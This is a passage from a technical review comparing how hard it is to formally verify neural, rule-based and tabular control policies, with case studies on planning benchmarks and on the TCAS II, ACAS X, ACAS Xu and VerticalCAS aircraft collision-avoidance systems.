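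This experiment meets the conditions for a fair comparison on task, property, time horizon and machine, and mostly meets the one on performance. Preparation was unequal, because Jain and colleagues broke ties in favour of shallower ensembles with fewer trees but did nothing comparable to make the networks easier to verify.

### Rules trained like a network

In *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (2026), Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different kind of rule-based policy. Their formula networks turn the state into yes-or-no conditions and combine these into formulas with AND and OR. They score each action by adding up the weights of the formulas that are true. Gradient descent can train such a policy much as it trains an ordinary network, but the result is a list of weighted rules.

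The experiments used formula networks trained to imitate neural teachers on 26 tasks. Some networks learned only which action the teacher chose, and others learned the score it gave to every action. The networks used either a separate condition for every value of every variable, such as "x = 3", or conditions from the task description, such as "y ≤ 5" or "x = y + 1". Each verification could use up to 24 hours and 16 GB of memory.

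| Policy | Runs reaching the goal | Runs that fail | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teachers | 83% | 6% | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Formulas, learned actions, one condition per value | 81% | 6% | 0 | 7 | 19 |
| Formulas, learned actions, task conditions | 82% | 5% | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| Formulas, learned scores, one condition per value | 52% | 18% | 2 | 3 | 21 |
| Formulas, learned scores, task conditions | 57% | 12% | 4 | 12 | 10 |

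Verification reached an answer on 16 tasks for the best group of formula networks, compared with 5 for the teachers. Where both finished, the formulas were often at least ten times faster to verify. The two largest improvements were from 1,523 seconds to 35 and from 22,528 to 43, and both ended in a proof of safety. The formulas did better even though Z3, which checked them, is less specialised than Marabou, which checked the teachers. In that respect, this result is stronger than the one for ensembles.

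But nearly all the extra answers were violations. No group of formula networks produced more proofs of safety than the teachers, which had four. Simulation also found unsafe runs for 18 of the 21 teachers that had timed out, so simulation and verification together settled 23 of the 26 teachers. Putrich and colleagues are right that simulation can never show that a policy is safe, but the difference between 16 answers and 5 still overstates what an engineer would gain from using rules.

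The counts also favour the rules because the formula networks had more attempts. For each task and each row of the table, Putrich and colleagues trained six formula networks with different widths and learning rates, and reported the one with the best verification result. Each task had only one teacher. An engineer can reasonably choose a policy this way, but the best of six attempts will usually beat a single attempt even if neither kind of policy is easier to verify.

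The way the rules were written mattered as much as using rules at all. With one condition per value, the formulas that learned scores timed out on 21 tasks, the same number as the networks. Using conditions from the task description instead shortened the average rule from 65 conditions to 8 and reduced timeouts to 10.

### A tree and a network for one drone

The drone that Schilling and colleagues verified allows a comparison in continuous time. In 2019, Radoslav Ivanov and colleagues had verified a neural policy that steers the same drone along a planned path. Schilling and colleagues trained a tree with 177 nodes and eight possible actions on 500 recorded decisions from this network.

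Ivanov's team had to split the set of starting positions into 16 parts to keep the errors small, and each part took between 10 and 59 minutes. Run one after another, all 16 would take between 2 hours 40 minutes and nearly 16 hours. Schilling and colleagues verified the tree for the whole starting set at once, in 84 seconds according to their table and 6.5 minutes according to their text. VeriXAI, the group behind the code, says in its instructions that each analysis runs twice because the first run also compiles the program. This may account for some of the difference between the two reported times, though Schilling and colleagues don't say so.

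Either time makes the tree look far easier to verify. However, the two results are four years apart and come from different tools and presumably different computers. Schilling and colleagues also don't report how often the tree agrees with the network or which follows the path more closely.

A later result suggests that much of the gap comes from the tools. The drone network that POLAR-Express verified in 13 seconds also ran for 30 control periods, but the drone's starting positions filled a square 0.025 wide, one-sixteenth the area of the 0.1-wide square used for the tree. Wang and colleagues therefore seem to have used one of Ivanov's 16 parts as their benchmark. If the other parts are no harder, verifying all 16 would take about three and a half minutes, which is between the two times reported for the tree. This estimate is rough because Ivanov's parts differed sixfold in difficulty. Even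 so, the drone comparison is at best weak evidence that trees are easier to verify.

### Converting a network without changing it

Unlike distillation, an exact conversion changes a policy's form without changing its decisions, so any difference in verification time must come from the form. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, measured this difference for ReLU networks that choose from a list of actions.

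Their example is a tiny network that gives action 1 a score of 0.001, action 2 a score of 0, and action 3 a score of r(x), the output of a ReLU unit with input x. The conversion first splits the inputs at x = 0, where the hidden unit becomes active. Below zero, action 1 always has the highest score. Above zero, action 3's score is x, so the conversion splits again at x = 0.001, above which action 3 scores higher than action 1. Action 2 never has the highest score, so it gets no leaf. At every split, a linear program checks whether each side contains any inputs, and the algorithm drops empty branches.

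For the network, a solver needs an extra variable z for the hidden unit and the condition that z equals either 0 or x, while for the tree it needs only the comparison of x with 0.001. In a formula for a run of 38 steps, the extra choice between 0 and x occurs 38 times, which gives up to 2³⁸ (about 275 billion) combinations.

Chang and colleagues first tried to verify whole runs, using a single formula for each. For a mountain-car network with one hidden unit, the solver exceeded the limit of 60,000 seconds (nearly 17 hours) on runs of more than 38 steps. For the equivalent three-leaf tree, it exceeded the limit on runs of more than 64 steps. On the cart-pole, it exceeded the limit for both networks and trees on runs of more than 10 steps.

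They then split the runs into short stretches and enclosed the reachable states in a box at the end of each. This let them analyse 200 steps for mountain-car and 25 for the cart-pole. The analysis was up to 21 times faster for the trees than for their networks on mountain-car, but only up to twice as fast on the cart-pole. The conversion took less than a minute for every network.

The number of inputs probably explains part of the difference between the two tasks. Mountain-car has two state variables and cart-pole has four. By the bound that Chang and colleagues prove, doubling the width of a network's only hidden layer can multiply the size of the tree by 4 with two inputs and by 16 with four. With two hidden layers, these factors become 16 and 256. Although the cart-pole networks had only eight units per layer, their trees grew faster than the mountain-car trees.

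The two policies in this comparison perform identically and were tested on the same task, property and solver, so it is the cleanest evidence that writing out a policy's cases can help. But the solver was a general one built on Z3 and Gurobi, and a modern network verifier might do as well on the original network. The improvement is also modest compared with the ratios for tree ensembles. Those ensembles made slightly different decisions from their teachers and had their own solver, which may account for most of the difference, but the tasks vary too much to separate the causes.

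The two policies are equivalent, so an engineer can verify the tree and run the network. This doesn't work with a distilled tree, as the Turtlebot ensembles showed.

### When a computer can list every state

If a plant has few enough states, whether a policy is rule-based or neural makes little difference to how hard it is to verify. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had two large language models write the weights of small neural policies directly, without training. Gross then verified each policy with the tool COOL-MC and the model checker Storm.

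COOL-MC starts at the initial state and evaluates the network to get an action. It adds every state that this action can lead to, evaluates the network in each of those, and continues until no new states appear. The result is a list of states and the probabilities of moving between them, which no longer contains the network. Storm then uses this list to compute the probability that the property holds. A tree or table that chose the same actions would give the same list, so Storm's computation would take the same time.

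The only extra work in verifying a network is evaluating it once in each state. In one of the tasks, a taxi picks up passengers and has to refuel on the way. The network has ten inputs, two layers of 32 units and six outputs, so each evaluation takes about 1,500 multiplications. The largest version of this task has 16,496 states, so evaluating the network in all of them takes at most about 25 million multiplications, which a computer does in well under a second. The difficulty of undecided ReLU units doesn't arise, because the network receives one exact input at a time.

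The approach stops working when there are too many states to list. Most of the tasks that Putrich and colleagues used have between 10⁸ and 10⁴⁵ states. At a million states per second, listing 10¹⁵ of them would take about 32 years. The smallest Beluga tasks have only about 10⁴ to 10⁶ states, so a computer could probably list them for either kind of policy. Continuous plants have infinitely many states. Predicate abstraction avoids the list by grouping states, but a solver then has to determine how the policy behaves on whole groups, so the policy's form matters again. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends this method to neural policies in probabilistic systems, where Storm would otherwise need the full list.

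### What distillation costs

Distilled policies are usually measured by how often they agree with their teacher, which is a poor measure of safety. In one run of Gross's experiment, a taxi had to have at least 4 units of fuel whenever it carried a passenger, until it had finished both jobs. The first network chose an optimal action in only 37.9 per cent of states but met this requirement with certainty, because its mistakes were in states that didn't affect the requirement. The language model then edited the weights, using a list of the states where the network was wrong. The new network chose an optimal action in 98.4 per cent of states but met the requirement with probability zero. A tree that copies its teacher 98 per cent of the time could fail in the same way.

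Some distillation methods therefore concentrate on the states where the choice of action matters most. A cart-pole can often recover from a push in either direction when the pole is near upright, but a wrong push when the pole is about to fall ends the run. Bastani and colleagues weight each state by the difference in expected reward between the best action and the worst. Their trees were about a tenth the size of those from a standard method that counts all mistakes equally, and they still performed perfectly on Pong and the cart-pole.

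How much performance is lost depends heavily on what the imitation has to learn. The formula networks that learned only the teacher's actions performed as well as the teacher on most tasks. Those that learned its scores were proved safe more often, perhaps because a low score for a dangerous action carries information about how bad the mistake would be. But they often could not reproduce the scores accurately. In six of nine tasks with a truck on a two-way line, the best of them reached the goal 50 to 70 percentage points less often than the teacher. Engineers can avoid part of this loss by choosing a policy separately for each task. When Putrich and colleagues did so and put safety first, an average of 82 per cent of runs reached the goal, and four policies were proved safe.

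Harder tasks also need larger imitations. The ensembles for four blocks had at most 20 trees, with depth limits of 4 to 8. One ensemble for eight blocks had 30 trees with a depth limit of 15, which allows almost a million leaves in total. Predicate abstraction finished all ten ensembles for four blocks within seven seconds but failed on three of the four for eight blocks. The networks become harder to verify too, so the ensembles may remain easier to verify than the networks even as both become impractical.

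The comparisons leave out the tasks on which learning fails. Jain and colleagues dropped a sliding-tile puzzle because neither networks nor tree ensembles learned to solve it. In the original Transport task, reinforcement learning produced no useful network, so they wrote a policy by hand, trained a network to imitate it, and then trained the ensembles to imitate the network.

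## Aircraft collision avoidance as rules, tables and networks

Engineers have implemented the same function, telling pilots how to avoid another aircraft, as hand-written rules, a computed table and neural networks. Researchers have analysed all three versions, but no one has proved that any of them prevents collisions throughout its operating range. The rules and the table are explicit, but both are too large for anyone to check by reading. Every result also depends on assumptions about the pilots.

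Analysts usually say two aircraft have had a near mid-air collision if they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They call the aircraft to be avoided the intruder.

### Hand-written rules: TCAS II

After a series of mid-air collisions, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided in the 1970s to develop the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. TCAS II, the version that most commercial aircraft in US airspace must carry, tells pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed when an intruder comes too close. Its requirements fill a 400-page document that describes a machine with many interacting states and the exact conditions for moving between them.

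In *Model Checking Large Software Specifications* (1998), Chan, Anderson and colleagues translated about 30 per cent of a preliminary 1993 version of the requirements specification for TCAS II, an aircraft collision avoidance system, into input for a model checker. The translated part combines the advice about each intruding aircraft into a single instruction for the pilot. Their model has 227 yes-or-no variables and about 10⁶⁵ possible states, but no check took longer than seven minutes on a workstation of the time.

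The checks were fast because the tool stored sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which took some work to keep small. A diagram that compares two altitudes grows exponentially with the number of binary digits if all the digits of one altitude come before those of the other, but only linearly if the digits alternate. In early attempts, one extra digit could raise the checking time from 10 minutes to more than 10 hours. After Chan and colleagues corrected the order, they used many more digits for altitudes and vertical speeds. The number of states rose from about 10⁴⁰ to 10⁶⁵, while the running time less than tripled.

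The model checker confirmed that TCAS II never advises a descent below 1,000 feet above the ground, given some assumptions about the parts outside the model. A similar ban on advice to descend faster below 1,450 feet failed because of a typing error. The specification had "greater than" instead of "at most", so the ban lasted only one step. Chan and colleagues had already noticed this error during the translation.

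The researchers also found a fault that was new to them. If TCAS II reversed its advice from "descend" to "climb", the display could show "climb" together with a target descent rate of at least 1,500 feet per minute. They did not have later versions of the specification, so they could not tell whether the fault had been fixed.

The explicit rules made these useful results possible, but the results cover only the policy. The model leaves out most of the logic that tracks intruders and works out the advice about each one. It also replaces two calculations with arbitrary values, because binary decision diagrams handle multiplication and division badly. It does not include pilots or the motion of the aircraft, so Chan and colleagues could not check whether two aircraft avoid each other when their pilots follow the advice.

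John Lygeros and Nancy Lynch had included the aircraft's motion in a 1997 analysis, as Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) recount in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*. They proved by hand that the aircraft keep a minimum vertical distance, assuming that TCAS had already told one pilot to climb and the other to descend. Their proof therefore covered the plant but assumed the policy's output, while the other analysis covered part of the policy without the plant.

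### A computed table: ACAS X

The FAA is replacing TCAS with ACAS X, the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System. Its designers used optimisation to produce its core rules instead of writing them by hand. They modelled how each advisory, or piece of advice to the pilot, changes the probabilities of the next states. They then gave a near mid-air collision a large penalty and each advisory a small one to discourage unnecessary advisories. A program computed the expected score of every advisory in every state on a grid. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between grid points and mostly chooses the advisory with the highest score.

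The grid in the version Jeannin and colleagues examined has 45 relative altitudes, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 101 distances, 187 closing speeds, 37 angles and 33 possibilities for the previous advisory, which gives more than 648 billion states. An engineer can look up the scores for any state, so the table is as explicit as a decision tree. But Jeannin and colleagues considered direct hybrid-systems verification of the table intractable.

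Instead, they worked out where each advisory is safe, without using the table. Suppose two aircraft fly level towards each other at the same altitude, and one pilot is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, which is 25 feet per second. The model assumes an upward acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, or about 8 feet per second squared. The aircraft reaches the required speed after 3.1 seconds, and its height gain after t seconds is then at least

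$$25t - \frac{25^2}{2\times 8.05} \approx 25t - 39 \ \text{feet}$$

This exceeds 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds, so the advisory is safe if the intruder takes longer than that to come within 500 feet horizontally.

The warning time an advisory needs depends heavily on the assumptions about the pilot. If the pilot takes five seconds to react and flies level until then, the advisory needs 10.6 seconds of warning. If the pilot may instead accelerate downwards at half the acceleration of gravity during the delay, it needs about 45 seconds. Jeannin and colleagues tested both assumptions but noted that the second may be unrealistic.

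A proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera X shows that no near mid-air collision occurs as long as every advisory meets the safety formula when ACAS X issues it. The proof covers any number of advisories, every pilot response within the assumed limits, and all values of the speeds and accelerations. It assumes that the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed and that the aircraft's horizontal velocities do not change. Because the formula does not depend on the ACAS X table, it also applies to later versions of the system.

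The formula has two forms. One refers to every future moment, which makes it easier to prove. The other needs only arithmetic on the current state, so a computer can test it quickly at every grid point. Jeannin and colleagues proved the two forms equivalent. Most of the work went into simplifying the arithmetic, which involved 18 variables.

### Where the table failed

In 2015, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues compared an earlier version of the table with the formula in 4,461,600 head-on states. The advisory failed in 44,306 of them, or about 1 per cent. In 11,524 of these, the aircraft were already too close for any advisory to help. In the other 32,782, a different advisory would have been safe.

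In one example, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second. The intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute, while the aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. If both carry on, they pass 20 seconds later, about 560 feet apart vertically. But ACAS X advises the pilot not to climb. A pilot who levels off with a vertical acceleration of a quarter of gravity climbs only another 68 feet, and the aircraft pass about 32 feet apart. Following the advice causes a near collision unless a later advisory corrects it. The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour by simulation and was already working on a correction.

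The designers objected that many of the failures were false alarms. ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it only if the danger grows, so an advisory that would be unsafe if followed forever may be safe for a few seconds. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a second formula, which accepts an advisory if a later one can still prevent the near collision.

They then checked the larger table under 16 combinations of assumptions about the pilot's reaction time and acceleration, which took about eight days on 480 processor cores. They applied the original formula only to states where no advisory was in force, and about 15 billion of these failed even though another advisory would have passed. Under the second formula, the number fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumptions, or at most 0.14 per cent of the table. In at least 11 billion other states,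 no advisory met the formula.

Some of these states are probably harmless, because the formulas are stricter than necessary, but others are real faults. In one, the aircraft are 1,500 feet apart and the intruder is 300 feet higher, descending at 3,000 feet per minute. ACAS X advises the pilot below to maintain a descent of 2,000 feet per minute, when advice to climb would have kept the aircraft clear of the intruder. Even its strongest later advice, to descend at 2,500 or more, cannot keep the aircraft clear if the pilot descends at only the minimum rate.

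Jeannin and colleagues call this comparison a test of the table, not a verification. They checked only the grid points, but in flight ACAS X interpolates between them, and its sensors are imperfect. The theorem about safe advisories is proved, but the table gives unsafe advisories at some grid points, and no proof shows that its advisories are safe between them.

### Forty-five networks: ACAS Xu

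ACAS Xu is the variant for unmanned aircraft. The version that became a standard test for network verifiers advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table was so large that researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it in about a thousandth of the space. An early prototype has 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 ReLU units. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network chooses the next advisory. The prototype is therefore still partly a switching policy, but it switches between networks instead of simple rules.

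When Guy Katz and colleagues introduced the Reluplex solver in 2017, they tested it on ten properties of these networks. It proved most of the properties on the networks they tried, found violations of others and sometimes ran out of time. One property requires the network to advise a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Today's best verifiers can prove or disprove such properties in seconds, as the 2026 competition showed. But a proof that the network advises a turn does not show that the turn is large enough, or that another network won't reverse it a second later.

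Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop instead. Earlier closed-loop studies of these networks had covered only particular encounters with small sets of starting states. Bak and Tran wanted to cover every direction and speed in the operating range, so they worked backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all possible near collisions into cells by position, speed, heading and last advisory. The coarsest division had 1,267,200 cells.
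2. For each cell, compute where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the networks on the grid points, and keep only the states in which they would have given the required advisory.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where ACAS Xu is not yet active.

If the search reaches that distance, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a near collision. The method only has to run the networks, so their size and structure hardly matter. Rounding the inputs in effect turns the networks back into a lookup table. Because of this rounding, a proof holds only for a system that rounds its inputs the same way, so Bak and Tran replayed each dangerous encounter with the original networks.

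The test conditions were easy for ACAS Xu. The intruder flew straight at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the drone followed every advisory immediately. The search still usually found a near collision within a minute, and the original networks produced it too. In one encounter, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when ACAS Xu turned it back into that path.

Simulation rarely finds these cases. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million random encounters contained about 17 near collisions on average. When the altitude difference was changing, finding one took roughly 21 million encounters. Nearly all the simulated near collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder. The backward search found a near collision with the drone flying at 964 feet per second, but the drone never flew faster than 343 feet per second in the simulated near collisions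 with a changing altitude difference.

Bak and Tran proved safety for drone speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. They proved this for the rounded system, checking for collisions once a second. At speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they again found near collisions.

Verification time depends heavily on the method. An earlier analysis took 227 processor hours to prove a related system, Horizontal CAS, safe at one fixed speed for each aircraft. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran's method proved the ACAS Xu networks safe in 61 seconds, or about two processor hours if all 128 processors were busy, even though those networks have twice as many units per layer. However, the slower method can also account for sensor errors and delayed responses, and it does not require the system to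 round its inputs.

### Did the original table have the same faults?

Bak and Tran did not run the original ACAS Xu table on the encounters in which the networks failed, so their results don't show whether compressing the table into networks caused the failures. There are reasons to suspect both the table and the networks.

The do-not-climb example shows that an optimised table can also give advice that causes a near collision. Such tables minimise the expected penalty over many encounters, which allows a few bad outcomes if they are unlikely enough. Designers who judge a system by its total number of simulated collisions can miss this problem, because the collisions it prevents outnumber those it causes.

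In another of Bak and Tran's encounters, the networks seem to have caused the failure. The encounter lasts 159 seconds, and a few seconds before the near collision the advice changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment, the intruder passes directly behind the drone, and the angle describing its position jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the failure. A table can avoid the problem by storing the same scores for both angles, but a network receives two very different numbers for almost the same direction. Replaying the encounters with the original table would show whether the networks are at fault.

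### Nine small networks: VerticalCAS

VerticalCAS is a simplified version of ACAS X that uses nine neural networks, one for each previous advisory. Each network has three inputs and five hidden layers of 20 units. The system chooses an advisory once a second. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) included it among the neural benchmarks in their *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*.

The aircraft with VerticalCAS starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder, descending at one of four speeds, and will come within 500 feet of it horizontally in 25 seconds. The benchmark requires the vertical distance to stay above 100 feet for ten seconds, even though the aircraft are still far apart horizontally. The pilot may respond to most advisories with any of three accelerations. The tools could not efficiently handle every possible sequence of accelerations, so the organisers allowed analyses based on the assumption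 that the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, or always the one that brings the aircraft closest.

Simple arithmetic explains the results. If an aircraft is descending at v feet per second and accelerates upwards at a feet per second squared, it loses v²/(2a) feet before it levels off. From the closest starting altitude, the smallest vertical distance is therefore 129 − v²/(2a) feet, provided the networks tell the pilot to stop descending at once. The value of a is about 9.4 with the middle response and about 8.05 with the worst.

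| Initial climb rate (feet per second) | Middle response | Smallest distance | Worst response | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | Safe | 109 feet | Safe | 105 feet |
| −22.5 | Safe | 102 feet | Unsafe | 98 feet |
| −25.5 | Unsafe | 94 feet | Unsafe | 89 feet |
| −28.5 | Unsafe | 86 feet | Unsafe | 79 feet |

The safety results from the competition agree with the distances from the formula in all eight cases. At −22.5, whether the system counts as safe depends on a difference of about 1.3 feet per second squared in the pilot's acceleration. At −25.5 and −28.5, no controller could pass, because even at a third of gravity, the highest acceleration the benchmark allows, the distance falls below 100 feet when starting from the closest altitude. A decision tree or a table would therefore fail too, so these failures are not evidence against neural policies.

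CORA and CROWN-Reach solved all eight cases, each in less than 0.4 seconds. JuliaReach covered only the middle response and gave the same four answers in at most 0.02 seconds. immrax reported no results. CORA and JuliaReach needed special algorithms because neither tool supports switching between several networks. CROWN-Reach checks at each step that the whole set of states gets the same advisory, so it never has to split the set at a switching boundary.

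The speed of these proofs is little guide to how long the full problem would take, because each proof covers only a band of altitudes four feet wide, a single initial speed and a fixed sequence of pilot responses. With three choices in each of ten seconds, the pilot could follow up to 59,049 sequences. Assuming the worst response every time doesn't necessarily cover the others, because a different response can lead to a different advisory.

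### Intruders that change course

The closed-loop analyses of ACAS X, ACAS Xu and VerticalCAS all assume that the intruder flies in a straight line. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) point out in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that such restrictions limit how far the guarantees for TCAS and ACAS X apply to real encounters. An intruder that starts accelerating upward at a quarter of gravity gains 100 feet in five seconds, which is the entire vertical margin that defines a near collision. A proof for straight flight can therefore stop applying within seconds, whether the advice comes from rules, a table or a network.

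Some restriction is unavoidable, though. As Bak and Tran note, a faster intruder that manoeuvres to cause a collision can defeat the system.
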